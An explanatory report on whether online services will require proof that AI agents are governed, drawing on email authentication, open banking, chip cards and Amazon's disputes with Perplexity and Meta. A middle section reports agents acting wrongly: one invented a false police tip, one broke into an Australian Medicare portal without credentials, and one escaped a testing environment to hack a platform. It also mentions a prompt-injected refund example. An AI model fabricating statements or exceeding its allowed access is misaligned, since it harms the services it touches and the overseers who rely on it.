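A short-lived key limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy. DigiNotar's false Google certificate was valid for two years and was in use for about seven weeks. If certificates had lasted a week, that one would have expired long before anyone noticed it.

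Browser makers and certificate authorities cut the maximum lifetime of website certificates from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and plan to reduce it to 47 by 2029. Short lifetimes are also useful for signed agent requests, because Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a leaked key immediately.

An intruder who still controls the signing system can make a new certificate when the old one expires. Renewal also has to involve a real decision about whether to issue a new certificate. Phone companies must periodically present their token to get new certificates, which should give the administrators regular chances to exclude a bad company, but a company can keep renewing as long as it keeps its token.

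### Logs that anyone can inspect

The DigiNotar break-in encouraged the development of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. An authority submits each new certificate to the logs, and their operators return signed promises to include it. Since 2018, Chrome has required these promises for newly issued certificates.

The logs only allow additions, and their hashes let outsiders detect if someone deletes or changes an entry. Google can therefore search for certificates that name its websites and investigate any it didn't request. An intruder could still issue a false certificate, but Chrome would reject it unless the intruder published it in the logs.

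A public log of certificates works well for Google because it knows which ones it asked for. A similar log could help an operator spot a false certificate for its agent. A log of phone calls would be less useful, because it could show that a company gave a call an A but not whether the caller had the right to the number. A public log of refund requests could let passengers recognise requests they never made, but it might expose everybody's travel plans.

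Logs can also record hardware. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a signed, append-only registry of processors and their physical locations. Sakurai notes that adding a machine requires a majority vote and costly evidence, such as members witnessing the machine in person. These requirements make a false entry harder to arrange, but the registry is more expensive to run than one organisation's own certificates.

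### Penalties for issuers

DigiNotar lost its business because a few browser makers could make its certificates useless. Phone companies have faced much weaker penalties. Lingo settled with the FCC for $1 million, or about $251 for each of its 3,978 false attestations. At the proposed base rate of $1,000 per false attestation, the fine would start at nearly $4 million.

Even a small chance of such a fine could deter a company that expects to stay in business. Suppose it earns one cent from each improperly attested call. With a $1,000 fine per call, false signing would lose money if the FCC collected on more than one call in 100,000. The threat is much weaker against a company with no assets, whose owners can close it and start another. The FCC therefore also wants companies to collect more information about who owns the businesses that send them calls.

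Heavy penalties may make issuers too cautious. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, worries that its users' calls could receive a C rating and that other companies might then block them. If an issuer of agent certificates were penalized for every bad agent it certified but lost little by rejecting a good one, it would have a similar reason to turn away small or unusual operators.

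### Evidence that fails separately

Combining several kinds of evidence helps most when they don't share a weakness. Suppose one fraudulent refund request in 100 gets past the operator's attestation, and one in 100 gets past the bank's statement about the card. If the two failures are unrelated, only one fraudulent request in 10,000 gets past both.

If two checks can fail for the same reason, the second may add almost nothing. A thief who controls a customer's phone could approve a refund with a passkey and also confirm it in the banking app. Three signatures from one operator are little better than one if the same intruder can use all three keys.

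### What a forgery costs and what it can earn

A well-designed signature makes it practically impossible to forge a signature on a changed card number without the private key. The protections around the signature are rarely that strong, because people can bribe employees, break into offices or tamper with machines. But these protections can still make fraud unprofitable. The FCC, for example, hopes its phone rules will create "friction that substantially undercuts the ability of bad actor providers to profit".

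If k is the cost of obtaining a forged credential, g is the gain from each fraudulent request, and n is the number of requests that succeed before someone revokes the credential, the fraud pays when

n × g > k

If k is $1,000, roughly the upper limit for the TEE.fail equipment, one $640 refund wouldn't cover it, but two would, and so would a single $5,000 refund. If each request earned only $2 in loyalty points, the forger would need more than 500 successful requests to make a profit. This calculation leaves out the server, the forger's time and the risk of prison, so the forger would need to earn more than this for the forgery to be worthwhile.

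The comparison should include everything the forger can take before the credential stops working. An attestation that costs more to forge than one refund is worth is poor protection if the same key works at 50 airlines. Short-lived keys and fast revocation reduce n, and logs can help people discover a false credential sooner. Evidence of a machine's location raises k, because the forger has to get into a guarded data centre or corrupt someone who works there.

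The airline also has to compare the cost of a check with the loss it prevents. If one refund request in 1,000 is fraudulent and each fraudulent request costs $640, the average loss is 64 cents per request. Even a perfect check would lose the airline money if it cost $2 per request. If the refunds were $50,000 each and the fraud rate were the same, the average loss would be $50 per request, and the $2 check would save money. For a fare search, an ordinary signature and a limit on the number of searches may be enough.

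This reasoning works less well when the attacker isn't after money. Whoever intercepted Google's traffic in Iran wanted access to people's communications, and may have been willing to pay far more than any refund is worth. A clinic that sends a patient's records to an agent can't undo the disclosure by reversing a payment, so it would have good reason to confirm the request with the patient through a separate channel first, even if the agent's proof would be expensive to forge.

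## Earlier cases in which receivers demanded proof from senders

An airline that found a check worthwhile would still need agents' operators to supply the proof. Email providers, banks, card networks and phone companies (through signed calls) have all demanded proof from senders they didn't control. Some of these demands changed the behavior of millions of senders within months, but one US rule never took effect.

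### Gmail's rules for bulk senders

Anyone can type any address into the From line of an email, much as any bot can put any name in its User-Agent string. Mail providers check the address with three techniques, which work with domains (the part of an address after the @):

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a signature to each message, which the provider tests with a public key that the signing domain publishes.
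- **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) tests whether the domain in the From line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the owner publish what providers should do with messages that fail.

The email authentication standards SPF, DKIM and DMARC were all at least eight years old by 2023, but many companies had set them up badly or not at all. According to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, this let attackers hide among legitimate bulk senders.

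In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would have to authenticate their mail from February 2024. Google applies its rule to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require these senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, while smaller senders need only SPF or DKIM. Bulk senders must also let people unsubscribe from marketing messages with one click and keep their spam rate below 0.3%. A company whose 5,000 daily messages all reach inboxes would hit that limit at about 15 spam reports a day.

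Publishing the records cost almost nothing. The expense was mostly staff time, especially at companies that send mail through several outside services. An airline might use one service for booking confirmations, another for its frequent-flyer newsletter and a third for customer surveys, and would have to set up each one correctly.

Google phased in enforcement. In February 2024 it began returning temporary errors for a small portion of the messages that broke the rules, according to HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*. Each error carried a code that identified the problem, such as 4.7.30 for a failed DKIM check. Google began rejecting messages in April, gradually at first. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes stricter enforcement from November 2025, with both temporary and permanent rejections.

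A service could phase in a demand for signed agent requests the same way, answering most unsigned requests for a few months and refusing them only after operators had time to respond.

### How fast senders complied

Google had already tried a milder rule in 2022, when it began requiring some form of authentication on all mail to Gmail. The number of unauthenticated messages users received fell by 75%. The drop includes mail that Gmail blocked, so it doesn't show how many senders added authentication.

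The 2024 rule further reduced unauthenticated messages. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's figures of a 65% reduction and 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024. If both figures use the same baseline, Gmail users would have been sent about 408 billion unauthenticated messages without the rule, and about 143 billion remained. Google also reported that 50% more bulk senders were following its recommended security practices.

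Valimail, which sells email authentication, has better evidence of what senders did. In the first 60 days of 2024, it saw 2.5 million domains publish new authentication or DMARC records, including more than half a million of the top ten million domains. That is fast for a change each domain's owner had to make separately.

In a survey by the email company Mailgun, 36.9% of senders said they weren't familiar with the new requirements. Some of them probably sent too little mail for the bulk rules to apply. But small senders can't always be sure they're exempt, since Yahoo's Marcel Becker said that any organisation regularly sending mass messages should consider itself a bulk sender, whatever the exact number.

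Microsoft began requiring the same three techniques in May 2025, with the same threshold of 5,000 messages a day. At first it sent noncompliant messages to the junk folder, and it said it would soon reject them. Most large senders had presumably done the work for Google by then, so Microsoft's requirement gave them little extra to do. Operators of AI agents would likewise have little extra work if a second airline accepted the proof they had built for the first, but much more if every airline wanted a different one.

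Honest senders could still have their mail blocked. In the comments under Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, one business wrote that Outlook had been blocking its messages for days even though SPF, DKIM and DMARC all passed. Another user suggested that the domain in the business's From line might not match the domain that the checks verified, and a valid signature from the wrong domain does not meet the requirement.

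### What an authenticated email can contain

A scammer can register a new domain, publish the required records and send scams from it that pass authentication. Authentication confirms only that the message came from the domain in its From line, and the bank named in the message may not exist.

Companies can also meet the rule without asking for much protection. Google requires bulk senders to publish a DMARC policy but accepts "none", with which a sender requests no special action when a message fails the DMARC check. An airline that complies this way makes its own mail easier to recognise but does not ask Gmail to reject forgeries.

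Gmail therefore still relies on filters that examine the messages themselves. Google claims that its defences stop more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and block nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day (SiliconANGLE, 2023). At that rate, up to 15 million a day could still get through.

DKIM protects individual messages better than the minimal Web Bot Auth signature protects individual requests, because a DKIM signature normally covers the body of the message. If someone changed a bank account number in a signed invoice, the check would fail. But DKIM doesn't stop anyone from resending an unchanged message, and spammers have sent large numbers of copies of a single message that carried a reputable company's signature.

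The limit on spam reports helps stop some of the spam that authentication misses. Google can link the reports to a domain and reject its mail, but only after enough people have received the spam.

### Licensed access to European bank accounts

Google could set its own terms because nobody could make Gmail accept a message, but European banks have much less freedom. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since 2018, gives customers the right to let other companies, called third-party providers, read their accounts or start payments from them. This is known as open banking.

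Suppose a customer of a bank in Berlin wants to use a budgeting app from a company in Lisbon. The process works roughly like this:

1. The company registers with the Portuguese financial regulator. It has to carry professional indemnity insurance or a similar guarantee. A company that also wanted to start payments would need a full licence.
2. It buys a digital certificate from a supervised certificate company. The certificate contains its registration number, the services it may provide and the name of its regulator.
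3. The app's server presents the certificate when it connects to the bank. The bank checks the certificate and learns which company is asking and in what role.
4. The bank asks its customer to authenticate, for example with a password and a phone.

The bank can't require the company to sign a contract first. Once the company has supplied the proof the law requires, the bank may refuse access only for "objectively justified and duly evidenced reasons" that relate to unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to its regulator.

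The providers pay for their own registration, insurance and certificates, and a company without them has no right of access. If a customer reports a payment they didn't authorise, their bank normally refunds them and then recovers the money from the provider if the provider was responsible. The insurance makes it more likely that the provider can repay the bank.

Compliance took longer than it did for email. The EU published the technical rules in March 2018, and they took effect 18 months later, in September 2019. Receivers that demand proof also have work to do. Banks had to build the interfaces that would receive the certificates, and third-party providers complained that many of them worked badly.

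A regulator can withdraw a company's authorisation before its certificate expires, so a careful bank also checks the regulator's register. The certificate also does not show whether the customer agreed to a particular payment.

When a customer approves an online payment, European law requires an authentication code tied to the amount and the recipient, which gives the bank evidence from the customer about that payment. If a provider changed €50 to €500 after the customer approved it, the code would no longer be valid. The code is close to the signed user authorisations in AP2, and is much stronger evidence about one payment than a licence. But, like the travel rule, it doesn't stop people from paying false invoices.

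### The American rule on refusing access

The United States took a different approach in October 2024, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalised a rule under section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* explains that the rule would require banks with at least $850 million in assets to share certain data, including the past 24 months of transactions, with companies their customers had authorised.

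The rule has no equivalent of the European licence, so a bank would have to check more itself. Under eCFR's *§ 1033.331 Responding to requests for information*, the bank has to answer only when it receives enough information to authenticate the customer and the company, confirm that the company followed the authorisation procedures, and identify the data requested.

The most relevant part for agents is CFPB's *§ 1033.321 Interface access*, which covers when a bank may refuse. A refusal must follow from the bank's risk-management policies, relate directly to a specific risk that the bank knows about, and treat similar companies alike. Two conditions are enough on their own to justify one:

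- The company "does not present any evidence" that its information security practices are adequate to protect the data.
- The company doesn't publish its legal name, website, contact details and Legal Entity Identifier (a standard code for identifying companies) in a form that both people and software can read.

A bank that used the first condition would refuse a request because the sender had shown no evidence of its own controls. This is probably the closest financial regulation has come to the demand an airline might make of agents. But the condition only permits refusal, so a bank could still accept the company.

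The rule doesn't specify what evidence is sufficient. A company that sent a weak security report would still have presented some evidence, so the bank would need to show that its refusal was reasonable in other ways. A certificate from a standards body that the CFPB recognises would count in the company's favour, but wouldn't guarantee access. All of this evidence concerns the company's security in general, and wouldn't show that the company had properly checked a particular request for someone's transactions.

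Nobody knows how well this would have worked, because the rule hasn't taken effect. Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) describes it as "a rule that exists on paper, but not in practice". Banks sued on the day the CFPB released the rule. According to the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*, a federal court in Kentucky stayed the compliance dates on 29 October 2025. The first of those dates, 1 April 2026, passed without consequence.

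The CFPB is now rewriting it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reported in August that the new proposal had gone to the White House office that reviews regulations. Such reviews normally take at most 90 days, so this one would have been due to end by early November, but no proposal appeared to have been published by early December. Its contents were still not public in August, so it isn't clear whether it will keep the provision on refusals.

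The 2024 rule prohibited banks from charging for access, but that is likely to change. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) reported in June that the CFPB intended to allow fees after a certain number of free requests. New York legislators have also introduced open-banking bills, which were still in committee in June.

Many banks have signed data-sharing agreements with companies such as Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, without waiting for the CFPB. They did so partly to end less secure ways of collecting data, according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux*. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule* reports that JPMorgan sought fees for access and then reached deals with Plaid and similar companies. Without a binding rule, a large bank can set many of its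 own conditions in these contracts, including what evidence of security it asks for.

Some banks have refused or limited AI agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't allow other companies' agents to log into customers' accounts or make transactions there, though customers can still give certain open-banking providers read-only access. Bank of America is limiting agents until it has worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise. Even excellent proof that an agent is governed would therefore not get it accepted at Citi, and at Bank of America the operator would first need an answer about liability.

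### Chip cards and the cost of not reading them

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard wanted US shops to demand better proof that cards were genuine. The networks could not pass a law, and cutting off every shop with an old terminal would have lost them a lot of business, so they changed who paid for fraud.

The magnetic stripe on a payment card gives a terminal the same data every time, so a thief can copy the data onto another card that the terminal can't distinguish from the original. A chip contains a secret key that is very hard to extract. For each payment, the chip uses the key to compute a new code from details such as the amount and a random number supplied by the terminal. The card issuer checks the code, and a code copied from one payment won't work for another.

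Until October 2015, the card issuer usually bore the loss when somebody used a counterfeit card in a US shop. The card networks then moved the loss to whichever side hadn't adopted chips. If a thief copied the magnetic stripe of a chip card and used the copy to spend $400 at a shop whose terminal couldn't read chips, the shop would normally lose the $400. If the shop had a chip terminal but the issuer hadn't put a chip on the card, the issuer would still pay.

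The liability shift left each merchant free to compare the cost of demanding proof, which meant buying a new terminal, with its own expected losses. Keeping the old terminal could be cheaper for a café that sold $4 coffees and almost never saw a counterfeit card. An electronics shop had a stronger reason to upgrade because it was a much better target for thieves.

US merchants took years to adopt chip cards. Visa counted about 392,000 US merchant locations that accepted them in September 2015 and 3.7 million, about 80% of storefronts, in June 2019. Petrol stations were slower because the equipment in their pumps was expensive to replace, and the card networks postponed the stations' deadline from 2017 to 2020 and then to April 2021.

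In 2016, a group of merchants sued the card networks, complaining that they had bought chip terminals but still had to pay for counterfeit fraud while they waited for the required certification. Agent operators could have the same complaint if airlines penalised uncertified agents before the certifiers could handle all the applications.

Chips were very effective against the fraud they were designed to stop. Visa reported that by March 2019, the value of counterfeit fraud at merchants that had upgraded was 87% lower than in September 2015. But thieves could still use stolen card numbers online, where no terminal reads the chip. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, a 2018 report by the Federal Reserve, gives these estimates for the first full year after the shift:

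| Type of card fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote, mostly online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |

Remote fraud was already growing before 2015 as people shopped online more, so chips didn't cause the whole increase. The figures still suggest a risk for any service that demands proof through only one of its channels. If an airline required proof of governance on its interface for agents but not for refund requests on its ordinary website, a dishonest operator would send its agent to the website.

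### 3-D Secure with and without a law behind it

Online merchants normally bear the loss from stolen card numbers. Since the early 2000s, however, the card networks have generally shifted losses from fraud to the card issuer when the merchant uses 3-D Secure and the issuer authenticates the buyer.

The early version of 3-D Secure often sent customers to a separate page and asked for a password they had forgotten, and some of them gave up. Suppose a merchant has $1 million in online sales, a 20% profit margin and $3,000 in fraud. If 3-D Secure removed all the fraud but drove away 2% of sales, the merchant would save $3,000 and lose $4,000 in profit. Many US merchants decided it wasn't worth using. A later version lets the card issuer approve low-risk purchases without interrupting the customer.

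European merchants had less choice, because the payment law that created open banking also required strong customer authentication for most online payments. This meant at least two separate kinds of evidence, such as a password and a phone. For cards, merchants usually met the requirement with 3-D Secure. The requirement took effect in September 2019, but regulators gave merchants and issuers until the end of 2020 to comply for online card payments because so many were unprepared. Issuers had to decline payments that lacked the required authentication, so merchants risked losing the sale as well as bearing the loss from any fraud.

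3-D Secure produces evidence only of who approved a particpurchase. That evidence can be wrong, because a thief can trick a customer into handing over the code from their phone. The liability shift also doesn't cover complaints about the purchase itself, such as an agent buying the wrong ticket.

### A security standard checked once a year

The card networks also wanted assurance about how well merchants protect card numbers, which they couldn't observe in any single payment. They created the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), first published in 2004. It has requirements for areas such as encryption, access to card data, software updates and the testing of security systems.

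Merchants have to follow PCI DSS, a private standard, mainly because their contracts require it. Card networks require acquirers to ensure that their merchants comply, and each acquirer writes this obligation into its merchant agreements. If a merchant doesn't comply, the network can fine the acquirer, which usually passes the fine on to the merchant. In the worst case, the merchant can no longer accept cards.

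The evidence depends on the merchant's size. A merchant with more than 6 million Visa or Mastercard payments a year needs an annual assessment, usually by an approved outside assessor. Most smaller merchants assess themselves using a questionnaire. Many also need an approved company to scan their internet-facing systems for weaknesses every three months.

None of this evidence is sent with a payment. A shop may handle 20,000 card payments a day under an assessment from last March, and the card issuer approves each one without any sign that the shop's security is still working. This keeps the cost per payment tiny, but the shop's security could fail long before the next assessment.

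According to the retailer Target, assessors certified it as compliant in September 2013. Intruders stole about 40 million card numbers from its systems that November and December. The assessment may have been too lenient, something may have changed afterwards, or compliance may not have been enough to prevent the theft. In any of these cases, a bank that saw the certificate in October would have learned very little about Target's security in December.

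Companies seem to let their controls lapse. Verizon's *2020 Payment Security Report* found that only 27.9% of the organisations it examined were fully compliant when assessors checked them between annual validations.

### What made senders comply

Senders supplied proof when they would otherwise lose something they valued. A company that wanted to reach Gmail users had to get its messages accepted by Gmail. A European budgeting app couldn't legally operate without its registration. A US electronics shop could ignore the chip-card rules, but then it had to pay for fraud committed with counterfeit cards.

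An airline has some of Gmail's power, because an agent that wants a seat on its flight or a refund for its ticket has to deal with the airline or one of its sellers. But a customer comparing fares can go elsewhere, so an airline that turned away agents without proof at the search stage might lose sales to a competitor that accepted them. It could be much stricter about refunds, where the customer has already paid. A small hotel would have trouble demanding proof on its own, and would probably depend on a card network, a booking site or a company such as Cloudflare to do it.

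Even a very large company can't impose every kind of proof. After strong public objections, Google abandoned Web Environment Integrity, a 2023 proposal to let websites check the software on a visitor's device.

The successful demands also relied on forms of proof already in use. SPF, DKIM and DMARC were established standards before Google required them from bulk senders, and European shops had been reading chip cards for years before the US liability shift. Operators can already sign their agents' requests, but an airline that demanded proof of a policy check today would first have to choose or invent a format.

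### How much the proof covered

The older systems differ in whether their evidence is tied to a single message or payment:

| Evidence | Tied to one message or payment? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| DKIM signature | Yes | A certain domain signed this message |
| European provider's certificate | No | A regulator has authorised this company |
| European payment approval | Yes | The customer approved this amount and recipient |
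| Security evidence under section 1033 | No | The company protects data adequately |
| Chip card's code | Yes | The genuine card took part in this payment |
| 3-D Secure | Yes | The issuer accepted the buyer as the cardholder |
| PCI DSS assessment | No | The merchant met the standard when assessed |

Evidence about a single payment shows who or what took part, and sometimes what the customer approved. Evidence about a company's controls comes from periodic assessments and general statements. None of these systems requires the sender to prove that it applied its own rules to a particular request.

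The receivers usually applied the rules themselves, as Visa does with the limits a customer sets for an agent. When a chip payment for a $400 television reaches the card issuer, the issuer checks the chip's code, then checks the account's balance and spending limits and looks for signs of fraud.

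## The argument that services will demand proof, premise by premise

Google could make bulk senders authenticate their mail because they wanted to reach Gmail's users and already had a way to comply. The argument that online services will make a similar demand of AI agents has five premises:

1. Receiving services bear real losses from badly governed agents.
2. Proof of governance would cut those losses more cheaply than substitutes such as logins, rate limits, deposits, human confirmation or refusing all agents.
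3. Refusing agents that lack proof would cost a service less in lost business than it saved.
4. Enough operators could supply the proof.
5. The service could rely on the proof, both technically and legally.

All five premises have to be true of the same service. Large losses at banks don't support the argument if only shops deal with agents that can supply proof. A regulator or card network could also force a service to demand proof even if the service loses money by doing so, but no public scheme yet does this for policy checks.

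### Losses caused by AI companies' own agents

Some of the best-documented cases of agents acting wrongly on outside sites in 2026 came from AI companies' own tests and research. In an automated exercise on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, think up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved homicide and included a Philadelphia police tip form. Claude invented a tip, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

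Anthropic's instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but didn't forbid filling in forms. The police flagged the tip as spam and didn't pass it on for investigation. Anthropic notified them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

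An OpenAI agent did something more serious on 19 June, when it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it entered the portal without an account or password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

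OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff saw it the next afternoon. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and ordered an urgent review, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

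Other agents have broken into companies. SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reports that OpenAI said its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after an agent escaped its testing environment. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be simulations. It judged this behaviour misaligned but thinks it is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack.

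That is a reasonable objection to treating these cases as typical, since a shopping agent has a different task and usually more safeguards than a model in a hacking test. The Philadelphia case is harder to dismiss, because Claude was only browsing the web and filling in a form.

None of the published accounts gives a financial cost for these incidents. The police had to deal with a false tip and the publicity that followed. Australia's government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and its security staff spent days confirming and fixing the flaw.

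Evidence of losses to merchants is weaker still. No public source gives a dispute rate for agents' purchases. Amazon has argued in court that a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity harms its store, but an appeals court sided with Perplexity in August on the question of irreparable harm, according to Retail Insight Network. So agents have caused trouble for public bodies and technology companies, but nobody has shown that they cost shops more than human customers do.

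### Whether proof would have prevented these incidents

If the Philadelphia form had required proof that an agent's tip had passed the operator's policy check, Anthropic could have honestly supplied it. A program looking for logins, purchases and personal data would probably have let the false tip through, though a person might argue that a false tip is destructive.

The police could instead have set their own rule, for example that a named person must have asked the agent to send the tip. Claude would have failed that check. But the form is open to the public, and some witnesses don't want to give their names, so the police would lose some real tips if they demanded proof from everyone. They could demand it only from agents, but they would first have to recognise which senders are agents.

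A plain signed request would have been more useful here. Anthropic is a well-known company that wasn't trying to deceive the police, so it would have had little reason not to sign. The signature wouldn't have stopped the tip, but the police could have called Anthropic in July, and it was the delay that they called "unacceptable".

Proof might have been more useful to the Medicare portal. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so it couldn't honestly have shown that those safeguards had approved its requests. If a separate system in front of the portal had blocked every visitor without such proof, the agent wouldn't have got in. But that system would also have blocked a student looking up public statistics in an ordinary browser.

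The portal also had a security flaw that a criminal could have used. Fixing the flaw protects the portal from both criminals and agents, while demanding proof leaves the flaw in place. The same is true of the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. An agent that exploits a flaw bypasses the step where the service decides whether to accept a request, so checking for proof at that step may not affect it.

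### Cheaper safeguards

A service that wants fewer bad requests has several older options. This table gives a rough judgement of how each would have worked in the two incidents and in the refund example, where text planted on a web page leads a customer's agent to request a refund to the wrong card.

| Safeguard | False homicide tip | Medicare portal breach | Refund to the wrong card |
|---|---|---|---|
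| Login | Stops it if the agent obeys its instructions, but deters anonymous witnesses | No help if an intruder can reach the flaw without logging in | No help if the agent has the customer's login |
| Rate limit | No help against a single tip | Might slow repeated attempts | No help against a single request |
| Deposit | Stops it if the agent can't pay, but deters witnesses | No help against a break-in | Gives the airline money to recover |
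| Human confirmation | Stops it if the agent can't pose as the person | No help against a break-in | Stops it if the customer checks the card |
| Refusing all agents | Works if the police can recognise agents | Works if the portal can recognise agents before the flaw matters | Works if the airline can recognise agents |
| Proof of a policy check | Passes under Anthropic's rules | Works if a separate system demands proof from every visitor | Stops it if the policy covers new cards |

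The table omits the simplest safeguard in the Philadelphia case, an ordinary check on the tip's content. The police flagged the tip as spam, which kept it away from investigators. That check works equally well on a false tip from a person, who would never need to supply proof of governance.

For a refund, the customer's confirmation is probably the best substitute for proof that the agent is governed. The airline could send the customer a message with the amount and the last four digits of the new card, and pay only after the customer approved the refund. This needs no agreement with the agent's operator. It also protects against a planted instruction that the operator's policy check missed, as long as the customer reads the message and a thief hasn't taken over their phone.

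Confirmation takes a lot of time when there are many requests. If a company's purchasing agent places 500 orders a day and a person spends 20 seconds confirming each one, that takes almost three hours a day. The person may also start approving everything without looking. The attestation experiments found that a machine can check a proof in milliseconds, so proof has an advantage for frequent requests.

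With a deposit, the airline doesn't have to understand the operator's policy, because it can keep the money if the agent causes a loss. But if the deposit had to cover every pending refund, an operator with 200 refunds of $640 waiting at one airline would have to tie up $128,000, which a large operator could afford but a hobbyist couldn't.

A rate limit takes little to implement and protects against agents that flood a site. It can also stop one faulty agent from making the same mistake a thousand times, though it can't distinguish a good refund request from a bad one. An airline would probably want a limit even if it also demanded proof that an agent is governed.

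Checking each proof takes little effort, but somebody has to write the rule, agree on a format, approve the operator's checking program and investigate failures. That work makes sense only if the service uses the proofs often.

So proof of governance is unlikely to be the cheapest protection for most requests. It could be the cheapest for requests that are frequent, expensive when they go wrong, and dependent on facts only the operator has, such as what the customer typed. A business that lets suppliers' agents change delivery orders all day might fit that description better than an airline handling an occasional refund.

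### Amazon's attempts to keep agents out

The best evidence of what merchants will refuse comes from Amazon. Before Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant, Amazon told it that Perplexity's AI products wouldn't be authorised to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

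Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* describes Amazon's complaint, which alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past the barrier. Amazon's lawyer then accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently" (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*), and Amazon sued in November.

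Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to stop Comet from making purchases on Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended that order and then cancelled it on 4 August.

The appeal was about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the court described Comet:

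1. The browser runs on the customer's own computer and loads the page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions on how to navigate the page.
4. The assistant carries out the instructions in the customer's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's in this account. The court concluded that the customer is the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help, and that the law concerns access by a person, no matter how advanced the tool is. It also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose customers to criminal liability.

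On 10 September an appeals court again rejected Amazon's attempt to block Perplexity's Comet. The court has written that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The August ruling decided only whether Amazon deserved a temporary order under these two laws, on the facts then before the court. It left open claims under contract and tort law. Amazon's amended complaint, filed on 21 September, relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Since the ruling depended on how Comet works, different facts could change the result.

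The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to let agents in. The evening before it filed the amended complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Muse runs on Meta's cloud computers, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), so Meta may find it harder than Perplexity to argue that only the customer accesses Amazon.

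### What Amazon and eBay want from agents

Proof of governance would settle few of Amazon's complaints about Muse. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon cited concerns about security, privacy and transparency. Amazon specifically objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, which a signed request would solve.

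Amazon also believes that Muse captures customers' login details. Meta answers that secure storage holds anything a user shares and lets the agent use the information without seeing it. Hardware attestation that covered the storage software might help Meta support this claim.

But Constantin reports that Amazon also complains about agents bypassing the personalised parts of its shopping pages. No proof about an agent's policy checks would change that. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, according to TechSpot, and an agent that goes straight to a product may never show its user an advert. Amazon therefore has a strong reason to keep out even a well-governed agent.

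Amazon says agents should operate openly and "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". It compares agents to food delivery apps, which need restaurants to take part. This is a demand for permission, so an operator could meet every technical requirement and still be refused.

eBay's terms have a similar effect. An update to its user agreement that took effect in February 2026 prohibited agents that buy on a user's behalf, bots driven by language models, and automated processes that place orders without human review, unless eBay gives permission. The agreement relies on a person's review or eBay's own approval, and doesn't offer proof of a policy check as an alternative.

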